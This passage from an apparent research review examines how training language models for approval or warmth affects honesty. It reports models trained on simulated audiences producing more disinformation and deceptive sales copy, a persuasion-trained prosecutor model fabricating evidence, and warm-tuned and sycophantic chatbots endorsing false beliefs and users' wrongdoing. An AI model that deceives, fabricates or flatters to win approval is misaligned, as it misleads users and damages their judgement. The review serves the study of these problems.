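El and Zou's summary makes the trade-off look more regular than it was because it combines results from different trained models. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the gain in win rate for the Llama model trained only on the audience's favourites, whose misrepresentation rate rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% is the rise for the Llama model trained with text feedback. The election figures combine Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's rise in disinformation. Only the social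 media figures describe a single trained model.

"Disinformation" has a narrow meaning here too, since the judge looked for numbers that did not appear in the source. In one case, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, and the trained model's post put the toll at 80. This is a real error, but the test would also flag harmless rounding and miss an invented quotation. The sales test was broader and covered unfair or deceptive practices. It could catch, for example, a watch case advertised as silicone when the product description named no material. People agreed with 88 of the 100 judge labels they checked.

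Most of the problems were rare. Qwen's disinformation rate on social media corresponds to about 17 posts before training and 49 after, while Llama's misrepresentation rate in sales corresponds to about 23 pitches before and 27 after. If the messages are treated as independent samples, Qwen's increase is far larger than chance would normally produce, but Llama's could easily be chance. The paper's standard deviations can't show whether an increase is due to chance, because they come from running the judge three times and mainly measure its consistency.

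A second set of experiments also suggests that the results are noisy. El and Zou replaced the biographies with basic facts such as age, education and income, and repeated the training. The untrained models never see the audience, so this change should not affect their results. Yet before training, Qwen's disinformation rate on social media was 1.66% in the first set and 2.70% in the second, while Llama's was 7.78% in the first and 5.86% in the second. Llama's 1.9-point difference is nearly as large as the 2.3-point fall that followed its training in the first set.

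With the second audience, the models' win rates rose by at least as much on average, but the harm was less consistent. Populist language and misrepresentation still increased, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average, and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. Across both audiences, El and Zou trained eight versions of the social media models. All eight won more approval than the untrained models, but disinformation, such as invented numbers, rose in three and fell in five.

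### What the human check covers

El and Zou also showed people pairs of sales texts, one by the untrained Llama model and one by the version trained with text feedback, and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. People chose the trained model's text 520 out of 925 times (56.2%), close to its 55.9% win rate with the simulated audience.

This is useful evidence that the simulated customers' taste in sales copy resembled real people's. The statistical test probably overstates the certainty, because it treats all 925 choices as independent although they came from 38 people judging 49 products. The check also does not cover the election statements or the social media posts, where disinformation rose most.

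It also does not show that false claims won the extra votes. The trained pitches may have been livelier, and only about one in 40 contained a misrepresentation, according to the judge. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pitch with and without an invented detail. They could also let participants read the original product description, since El and Zou note that real users may recognise and penalise fabrications.

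### Separating approval from fine-tuning

El and Zou's experiment lacks an important control. Any further training can weaken a model's earlier habits, including caution about unsupported claims. The researchers could have tested for this by training one copy of the model on randomly chosen messages and another on the losing messages. If those copies had invented as many numbers, the audience's taste would not be the cause. Text feedback needs its own control because it also trains the model on 20 comments for every winning message.

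In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to play the prosecutor in criminal cases from the records of London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence. Another language model played a juror and gave its probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the change in that probability. Because the list was complete, the researchers could count any evidence outside it as fabricated.

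The smaller of two prosecutor models raised a sceptical juror's probability from 10% to an average of 59% before training and 96% after. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. With a neutral juror, who started at 50% and was easier to persuade, fabrication appeared in 73% of trials, compared with nearly all trials with the sceptical juror. Misrepresentation and fabrication were among the tactics most closely associated with a change in the juror's view, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between the two kinds.

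Wei and colleagues then subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of dishonest or coercive tactic the prosecutor used, on a scale where a move from 0% to 100% would earn 1. With this penalty, training reduced the average number of such tactics by 57% for the smaller model and 55% for the larger one. Reinforcement learning thus increased or reduced these tactics depending on what it rewarded, so fine-tuning in general would not explain the effect. But the penalised models gained much less persuasive power, and the penalty worked better against coercion than against fabrication and other distortions.

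Two milder remedies did little under the original reward. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt reduced their use at first, but the effect faded during training, much as El and Zou's instruction to stay faithful to the facts failed to prevent errors. Training the prosecutor to recognise fabricated evidence made it nearly perfect at that task, but it still used about as many forbidden tactics as before. This suggests that a model may make false claims that earn a reward even if it can identify such claims when asked.

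The same language model acted as the juror, judged the tactics and supplied the penalty, so any blind spot it had would affect the whole experiment. Still, *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task. A Qwen model trained to get the best deal for itself in negotiations became more deceptive, although nothing in the reward favoured deception and a penalty kept the model close to its starting version.

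These rewards were much narrower than those used in ordinary chatbot training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of openly published models after each stage of their normal training. Most of the sycophancy was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any training on people's preferences. Preference training increased it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. One test measured how often models gave up correct answers when a user objected. Preference training raised that rate from 60.5% to 63.8% for OLMo 3 but lowered it from 53.4% to 48.0% for SmolLM3.

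The findings of Yang and colleagues do not contradict the experiments with simulated users. Those experiments repeatedly updated a model to satisfy simulated users who rewarded harmful or misleading replies, whereas Yang and colleagues studied fixed preference datasets that mixed many kinds of judgement. Approval may also have influenced the earlier training stage indirectly, since developers often take their example answers from chatbots already trained on preferences. But a high sycophancy score in a finished chatbot does not establish that preference training caused the sycophancy, and a developer who corrects only that stage may leave most of the problem in place.

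## The Oxford experiment on training models to sound warm

Training a chatbot to sound warm can make it less accurate, even if nobody trains it for approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, of the Oxford Internet Institute, trained chatbots only to imitate friendlier replies, a method they call warmth fine-tuning. The chatbots then made more factual mistakes. The researchers published the results as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* in *Nature* in April 2026.

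Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether a change of style alone can affect accuracy. They used no engagement signal, so nobody rated or voted on the replies and no reward model scored them. The experiment is still relevant to engagement because companies often choose a warm style because users like it. Soon after launching GPT-5, for example, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" because users had found it too formal, according to BGR's *AI Personality Changes*. The company added touches such as "Good question" and said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

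### Making the models warmer

The researchers started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared publicly. They filtered out unsuitable material, sorted the rest into types such as factual questions, creative writing and advice, and sampled equally from each type. This gave them 1,617 conversations with 3,667 model responses. They included refusals so that training would not teach the models to stop refusing harmful requests.

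The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite every response as if the user's closest and most supportive friend had written it. They told it to show empathy, offer reassurance and use an informal "we", but also to keep all the facts and add little length. They compared only 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, just over 1% of the total, so some changes of content may have gone unnoticed.

Rewriting text to sound kinder can change its factual content. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) tested this on medical replies using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Modestly increasing empathy preserved more than 90% of the factual content. Asking for "extreme" empathy nearly doubled the length and cut factual precision by 13 percentage points, mainly because the longer replies contained unsupported additions. The Oxford instruction to keep additions short should have limited this problem.

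Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on the warm replies: Llama-8b and Llama-70b from Meta, Qwen-32b from Alibaba, Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. They tested each model after two passes through the data, because warmth rose little after that. They measured warmth with GPT-2, an older language model, which estimated how likely a text was to follow openings such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said". A text scores higher if it is more likely after the friendly openings than after the others. Human raters also found the trained models' replies warmer.

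### How much accuracy fell

The researchers asked each original model and its warm version the same questions. The models gave free-text answers, which GPT-4o marked.

| Test | Subject | Questions | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam problems, reworded as questions about a relative | 500 | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 500 | 8.4 points |
| MASK Disinformation | Conspiracy theories and similar falsehoods | 125 | 5.4 points |
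| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 500 | 4.9 points |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the test. After adjusting for differences between tests and models, Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth fine-tuning raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes and tell people what they want* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin, while the warm one began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and claimed that declassified documents supported the escape.

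The researchers also added personal remarks to the questions. When users expressed sadness ("I'm feeling down about everything lately"), the gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference on average, and admiration for the chatbot narrowed the gap to 5.24 points.

The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, but not all of that is sycophancy, because the warm models also made more mistakes when the user gave no opinion. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports a gap of 7.6 points without a false belief and 11.0 with one, so the false belief added about 3.4 points.

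GPT-4o marked the answers leniently, counting an answer as correct if any part of it contained the right information, so the models did not lose marks just for adding sympathy. Two of the researchers also marked 235 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 90% and 86% of them. The researchers excluded refusals from every test except disinformation, where a refusal counted as correct. Excluding refusals may slightly favour the original Llama models on medical questions, because they refused about 12 times as often as the warm versions and may have refused the harder questions.

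A friendly tone may also make mistakes easier to believe. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people agreed with a chatbot's wrong answers more often when its tone was warm, although the tone did not significantly affect their overall accuracy or how often they checked the answers.

### Why "30% less accurate" is misleading

In the abstract of the Nature paper, Ibrahim and colleagues write that warm models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Every average in the table of tests is lower than that. The 2025 version gives results for each model, averaged over the four tests, which help to explain the range:

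| Model | Rise in errors, plain questions | Rise in errors, sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0.3 points | 15.1 points |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 points | 6.9 points |
| Llama-70b | 4.8 points | 10.2 points |
| Qwen-32b | 9.7 points | 27.5 points |
| Mistral-Small | 15.1 points | 13.9 points |

The researchers tested 18 wordings on each of the five models. Errors rose by ten points or more in just over a third of the 90 combinations, mostly with Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b. The range in the abstract therefore describes the larger effects, not the typical one.

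Some reports misstated percentage points as percentages. The press release by Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) described warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate". Trujillo Velásquez's *Los chatbots de inteligencia artificial "amables" cometen hasta 30% más errores* (2026) reported up to 30% more errors. Cherwell's *Oxford study warns ‘friendly’ AI chatbots are more likely to mislead users* (2026) reported a rise of 10 to 30 points for every model and every task, which is wrong even for the averages.

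GPT-4o's accuracy on plain questions fell from 91.9% to 87.8%, a loss of 4.1 percentage points, or about 4% of its original accuracy. Its error rate rose from 8.2% to 12.2%, which is about 50% more errors. Across the four tests, errors rose by an average of 60% relative to the original rate. Describing the result as "30% more errors" therefore understates the typical relative increase, and "30% less accurate" greatly overstates the typical loss of accuracy.

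### Testing other explanations

Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether fine-tuning had damaged the models more generally, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The warm models scored about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. General damage and weakened safety training are therefore unlikely to explain the other four models' errors. A company relying on these standard tests could also miss the problem. The warm models may have retained the facts but become less likely to state them in conversation.

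Answer length explains very little of the increase in errors. The warm models wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters against 877, and shorter answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But after the researchers adjusted for length, warmth fine-tuning still raised errors by 6.99 points, compared with 7.43 before the adjustment.

In the most informative check, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a "cold" style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral, then trained Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on them. Changes in the cold models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. These models made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons. Training on these conversations therefore does not inevitably make a model of this size less accurate.

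According to the 2025 version, GPT-4o made the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. If the warm rewriting had introduced factual errors, many would have remained in the cold replies, so errors in the training data are also a less likely cause.

In its announcement, the University of Oxford concluded from this check that "Warmth itself is the cause". Ibrahim and colleagues conclude more cautiously that changes related to warmth "probably" drive the loss, and acknowledge that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. For example, concise, direct replies may be better training for factual questions, which could explain Llama-70b's improvement. The cold check also left out Mistral-Small and Llama-8b, which lost the most and the least, respectively, on plain questions.

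The researchers also made Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o warmer with a system prompt instead of training, which avoids any side effects of fine-tuning. The accuracy losses were smaller and less consistent than with fine-tuning. In the 2025 results, the warm prompt made Llama-70b 4.4 points more accurate on plain questions, but 3.7 points less accurate when a sad user stated a false belief. Qwen-32b lost 4.1 points on plain questions and 9.3 when the user stated a false belief. Warm instructions alone can therefore lower accuracy, but they do not always do so.

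*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern using prompts that made a chatbot more or less sycophantic. The more sycophantic versions were less accurate when users pressured them, although their general knowledge stayed about the same. That experiment varied agreement rather than warmth, so it supports only part of the Oxford result.

### Possible causes

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that warmth and honesty often conflict in the human writing that models learn from. People soften bad news and tell white lies to protect a relationship, so a model may learn that friendly language goes with avoiding contradiction. Training it to sound warmer could then also make it contradict people less.

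Alternatively, earlier training on human preferences may have led the models to favour warmth over correctness, since raters tend to reward agreement. Warmth fine-tuning would then strengthen that tendency. If so, an engagement signal may have contributed indirectly, even though the Oxford team did not use one.

The experiment cannot show which of these explanations is right, because all five models had already been through their developers' post-training. Repeating it on models with no preference training would help. If these models lost as much accuracy, human writing would be the more likely source.

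The researchers are also unsure how large the effect is in real products. They used varied conversations and questions with clear answers, and companion apps that train on more intimate conversations might do worse. But large companies may use better training methods, and users may rarely combine sadness, a false belief and a factual question in one message. The five models also date from 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

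### The missing comparison

The Oxford team never trained a model on the original replies, with their tone unchanged. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) did so in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the dataset on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained two versions of each of three models with about eight billion parameters, one on the original replies and one on warm ones. The next table averages the changes on MedQA, TruthfulQA and TriviaQA, which the Oxford team also used.

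| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −4.3 points | −6.0 points |
| Qwen3-8B | −5.7 points | −6.3 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | −9.0 points | −5.3 points |

Accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a mismatch between the training data and the tests. The models learned from long, varied chats, but the tests are mostly short questions with definite answers.

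This is a serious objection to attributing the whole loss to warmth, at least in small models, but it does not refute the Oxford result, because the studies differ. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations, which gave training more opportunity to change the models. Their models were also much smaller than the open models in the cold check, and Ibrahim and colleagues had found signs of general damage in Llama-8b. Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions of MedQA and TruthfulQA, while the Oxford models wrote free answers, which leave more room to soften a correction. Training the larger Oxford models on the unchanged replies would test the objection more directly.

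A further experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that tone still matters. They put together 4,803 training examples that matched the skills in their tests and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies to the same prompts. One set was always warm, and the other was adaptive, with a direct tone for mathematics and law, a professional one for medicine and safety, a firm one for prompts that invite sycophancy, and a warm one for emotional support.

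With these better-matched data, the always-warm models lost at most three points on any of the three factual tests. Their scores fell more on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise appears to believe. The adaptive models scored higher on this test than the always-warm ones in all three cases. Llama's score fell from 50% to 27% with warm replies and to 42% with adaptive ones. Qwen's fell from 31% to 22% with warm replies but rose to 51% with adaptive ones. DeepSeek's fell from 68% to 55% with warm replies and to 62% with adaptive ones. However, the test has only 125 questions, and firm and warm replies may differ in content as well as tone.

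### Attempts to train for both

Matching tone to the question is one way to keep warmth where it helps, but the gains so far are uneven. In the same experiment, this adaptive training lowered Llama's score on a programming test from 43% to 32%. The models also remained highly sycophantic on questions of opinion, with Llama disagreeing with the user in about 10% of cases, up from 4%. The always-warm models scored highest for empathy in 17 of 18 comparisons, so the adaptive ones lost some of the warmth the training was meant to add.

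Shi and colleagues also rewarded one Qwen model directly for empathy, with smaller rewards for answer quality and suitable length. Its empathy improved, but its factual recall and honesty got worse. This experiment is closer than the Oxford one to optimising for approval because it used a reward signal, but it was a single training run on one model.

Ibrahim and colleagues propose rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, but they have not tested either method. In *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cheung and Yang (2026) trained models on calm, warm replies to disagreeable users, which made the models warmer and less compliant with harmful requests. Their main tests measured safety, so the results do not show that such training protects factual accuracy.

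Commercial developers have also used targeted data. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it had added training examples on relationship guidance to Claude Opus 4.7. The model was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in such conversations, and it improved in other areas too. But a fall in sycophancy does not show that a model has stayed warm, since a colder model might also flatter people less.

Researchers disagree about how easily the two traits can be separated inside a model. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) compared the internal directions associated with false agreement, correct agreement and praise. The directions for false and correct agreement were almost identical in the models' early layers but diverged sharply in the middle layers, while praise had a separate direction throughout. This suggests developers could reduce false agreement without affecting correct agreement or praise.

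*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) tested warmth itself, with less encouraging results. The researchers tried to make models warmer and less sycophantic by adjusting their internal activity along a direction for each trait. The two directions overlapped, and reducing sycophancy also reduced warmth, even after the researchers mathematically removed the overlap. Praise and warmth are different traits, so the two findings are compatible, but they make it unlikely that a simple adjustment will be enough.

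*FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. A prompt that stressed facts made every model less sycophantic, but most models then failed more often to give deserved support, and about half of these new failures were severe. Without that prompt, 94% of the sycophantic failures came after the chatbot's first reply. The Oxford team asked each question in a single message, so its tests could not detect sycophancy that builds up over a longer conversation.

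## How agreeable chatbots affect the people who prefer them

The Oxford team's questions had known answers, unlike personal questions such as whether someone owes a friend an apology. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng, Lee and colleagues measured how often chatbots side with the person asking and how this affects that person's judgement.

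### Measuring flattery without an answer key

Cheng and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, in which a chatbot affirms users themselves, including their actions and self-image. A chatbot can do this even while contradicting what the user says, as when it answers "I think I did something wrong" with "You did what's right for you".

The researchers tested 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, on three sets of material:

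- 3,027 requests for everyday advice, which Reddit users or professional columnists had already answered
- 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum Am I the Asshole, where members decide who is to blame in a conflict, all of them posts in which the forum had blamed the writer
- 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work

They then calculated how often each model endorsed what the user had done or planned to do:

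endorsement rate = affirming replies / (affirming replies + non-affirming replies)

In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they used GPT-4o to sort the replies to both the advice requests and the statements. The formula leaves out replies that took no explicit side, because GPT-4o agreed reliably with human judges only on the clear cases. For a typical model, this left 885 of the 3,027 advice requests. Counting the excluded replies in various ways did not change the pattern.

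On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure appears to be in percentage points, which makes the difference larger than a relative increase of 49%. On the advice requests, people endorsed the user's actions 39% of the time, and the paper reports a rate 48% higher for the models. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, which describes the paper's charts, places individual models between 38 and 55 points above people. The average model therefore endorsed the user in about 87% of the replies that took a side, more than twice the human rate. A relative increase of 48% would give only 58%, below the rate of even the least agreeable model.

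When the models had to choose between two verdicts on the Reddit posts, they cleared the writer 51% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for one of the Qwen models. One writer had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top comment explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the writer's intention to clean up "commendable".

The researchers treated the forum's verdict, taken from the top comment, as the correct answer. Votes also measure popularity, but the voters are bystanders with little reason to please the writer. A more serious weakness is that the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong in every post. People therefore score 0% by construction, and a model that answered at random would clear about half of the writers. The 51% shows that the models often disagreed with the forum, but it doesn't show whether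 the cause was flattery or poor judgement.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* reports a test of flattery that doesn't require an independent judgment of who was at fault. The researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 1,591 conflicts, each described once from each side. In 25% of the conflicts, the model told both sides that they were not at fault. This rose to 63% when a prompt instructed it to flatter users strongly. Sometimes nobody is to blame, but the conflicts were the same in both conditions, so the increase reflects the model's tendency to please whoever is asking.

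Sycophancy looks less common in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports it in 9% of about 38,000 real conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. When users pushed back against Claude's answer, the rate was 18%, twice the rate in other conversations. These figures aren't directly comparable with those of Cheng and colleagues, because Anthropic studied newer models and used another Claude model to check for signs such as excessive praise or giving in when challenged.

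### Three experiments on personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States to find out how such replies affect people. They preregistered all three, recording their analysis plans before collecting the data.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum. In each conflict, the forum had blamed the writer, but GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or sided with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply's tone was warm or machine-like. In the other, some participants were told that a person had written the reply.

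In the remaining experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it in a live chat with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified.

Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the conflict, for example by apologising or changing their behaviour. The table shows how ratings differed between people who got the agreeable replies and people who got the critical ones.

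| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 points (62%) | −1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined conflict, source varied | 801 | +1.53 points (43%) | −1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 points (25%) | −0.49 points (10%) |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three. Average willingness to make amends was about 4.4 with the agreeable chatbot and 4.9 with the critical one, so the typical participant had not ruled it out. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote to the other person, and 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an agreeable one. This may be because the agreeable replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

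The effect persisted when replies had a neutral tone and when participants knew the adviser was an AI. Participants trusted a reply more when they thought a person had written it, but agreement influenced their judgement about as much in either case.

The effect was stronger among participants who saw the adviser as objective, and a chatbot can easily seem objective. According to Stanford's announcement (2026), the models rarely told users outright that they were right and tended to use neutral, academic language. In one example, a user had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that the user's actions, "while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

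### Why satisfaction ratings miss the fault

Participants preferred the agreeable adviser, rating its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the tone experiment and the live chat, they also reported 6% to 9% more trust in it and rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again.

A company comparing the two chatbots would see the agreeable one score higher on all of these measures. The ratings can't show that users have become less willing to make amends, because the users believe they were right and the friends who never get an apology don't rate the chatbot. OpenAI's A/B test before its April 2025 update had the same limitation.

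Ratings from real users follow a similar pattern. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, moral judgements or actions, for instance by confirming an unfounded suspicion. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted or made moral judgements against their own values, probably because many of them had already expressed regret.

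Training need not reproduce this preference in full. The same researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited such replies and used a reward model to choose among up to 32 answers to each. Anthropic had trained the reward model to favour honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not much change the rate of potentially distorting ones. The honesty and harmlessness criteria may have offset users' preference for these answers, but they did not make them much rarer.

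### The missing neutral adviser

The live-chat experiment compared an approving chatbot with a critical one. The critical chatbot had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. No outsider had judged these conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right, and for them the critical chatbot gave worse advice. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic, rather than from flattery making them less so. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

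Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team includes Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In one experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one. The experiment measured different outcomes from the *Science* paper, so the two do not contradict each other, but it suggests that one agreeable conversation may do less harm than the comparison with a critical chatbot implies.

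Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group with no chatbot. Their 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning before making decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with someone else. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, AI advice brought the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together by 0.22 standard deviations, apparently because even slanted advice contained useful information. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic weakened this effect, but did not leave people significantly further apart than having no chatbot. Most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected AI advice to push people with opposite leanings further apart.

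This is good evidence that a sycophantic adviser can still be better than none. But many of these decisions involved facts or calculations that a chatbot could supply. It can add much less independent information about a personal conflict when it has only one side's account.

### Are online strangers a fair standard?

In July 2026 *Science* published a letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng agreed that training on users' preferences predictably produces sycophancy, but questioned whether highly rated comments and expert answers, the human standard for comparison, reflect how people treat each other in person. "Humans are also likely to behave sycophantically," Meng wrote (quoted in Simanaitis, 2026, *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy*). Chatbots might therefore flatter people more than Reddit commenters do, but no more than friends do.

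Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right comparison depends on the role people expect AI to play. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an assistant, so no single human standard is perfect. For their comparison, the researchers chose outsiders with no stake in the conflict, because people often see AI as neutral and objective. Judgements from online crowdworkers led to the same conclusion. Cheng and colleagues concede that it is still unclear whether the gap would be larger or smaller with close friends.

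The reply is persuasive for users who want an outside opinion, and participants in the experiments often described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Meng's objection also weakens the 49% figure much more than it does the experiments. If friends flatter as much as chatbots do, chatbots are less unusual, but a chatbot's flattery can still make someone less willing to apologise. In the experiment that varied the source, agreement had a similar effect when participants thought it came from a person.

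### Support without endorsement

Meng also warned that making chatbots less sycophantic could make them seem less empathetic. People sometimes need support more than a verdict, and a test that treats all support as sycophancy would penalise good replies. *FIGS* gives the example of a user whose peers have just humiliated them for believing the earth is flat. A good reply says clearly that the earth is round and acknowledges how painful the experience was.

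Automated tests can confuse warmth with endorsement. ELEPHANT, a test of social sycophancy by Cheng and other researchers, includes a score for validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that this score counted 73% to 92% of warm replies from Qwen models as validating, even though those replies also told writers they were at fault. The score could also miss real endorsement. The models trained for that paper endorsed writers at fault 6 to 25 points more often than before training, but the validation score barely moved. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes AI judges wrongly counting sympathy for someone else in the story as validation of the user.

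These problems are less serious for the *Science* paper's main figures, which count explicit endorsement of an action. For the Reddit posts, the models gave only a verdict, so their answers had no warm language that could be misread as endorsement.

Users disagree about how much affirmation they want. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined posts about ChatGPT. Some users defended its affirmation as helpful, including one who wrote as a mental health professional. Others lost motivation when they realised their confidence rested on flattery instead of a real assessment. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found that people tended to view the excitement in sycophantic behaviour favourably, but not the obsequiousness.

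### Longer use and the demand for candour

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. They gave each participant an agreeable, neutral or challenging chatbot, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical approval could be harmful.

People who used the agreeable chatbot felt more understood by it than people who used the neutral one did, and the feeling grew over time. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 in the neutral group, although both groups spent about the same amount of time with other people. The groups did not differ significantly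 in intellectual humility.

Repeated use slightly affected people's relationships, but there was no clear sign that it made them more self-righteous, although the single conversations in the *Science* paper might suggest it would. Three weeks is too short to show whether the effects would grow or level off over months or years.

Throughout that time, participants found the agreeable chatbot more helpful than the others. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. The agreeable chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third in an even split. People who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

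Users also gave lower ratings to a more candid chatbot in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, where 200 people discussed policy questions such as a four-day working week. The version instructed to put accuracy before agreement scored 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary model. The instructions changed the chatbot's manner as well as how often it agreed, so users may have disliked how it expressed disagreement, and a more tactful version might have scored higher.

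However, users do not seem to want ever more flattery. In the same experiment, the extra-sycophantic versions earned no better ratings than the ordinary model. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. The researchers also sent their standard opening messages to 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time. Users' preferences may therefore limit how flattering chatbots become, but they give companies little reason to make chatbots more candid.

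## AI videos and articles made for social media feeds

Audience approval can shape AI content on social media even when nobody uses that approval to train a model. Anyone can use an ordinary image or video generator to post many versions of an idea, then make more of whatever draws the most views. In El and Zou's simulated social media task, the audience's votes changed the model, but on a real feed the model can stay the same because makers and the platform's ranking system select among its outputs.

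### From cheap videos to copied hits

Making AI content for social media feeds depends on low costs. *‘Side job, self-employed, high-paid’* (Tang and Wikström, 2024) describes makers of AI videos, many of them in China, India and Vietnam, who work from home with just a phone. One of them, Xiaonan, ran six TikTok accounts with more than 100,000 followers each and earned over US$5,500 from TikTok in one month. He said he was profiting from a "productivity gap" because he could produce far more than people who don't use AI.

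Tang and other researchers observed and interviewed Chinese makers of AI videos between 2023 and 2025. *Behind “AI slop”* (2026), a summary from the Australian research centre ADM+S, describes how these makers work. They look for content that has already gone viral and turn it into a formula of prompts and templates. They test the formula before producing videos in bulk, post from several accounts and drop formats that attract little attention. A typical maker could produce more than 50 videos a week. One format shows animals doing a "motorbike dance", and some of these videos have had tens of millions of views.

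Ranking systems record whether people keep watching a video and use this to decide how widely to show it. Makers then copy the videos that did well. This selection process resembles best-of-N sampling, with viewers in place of the reward model.

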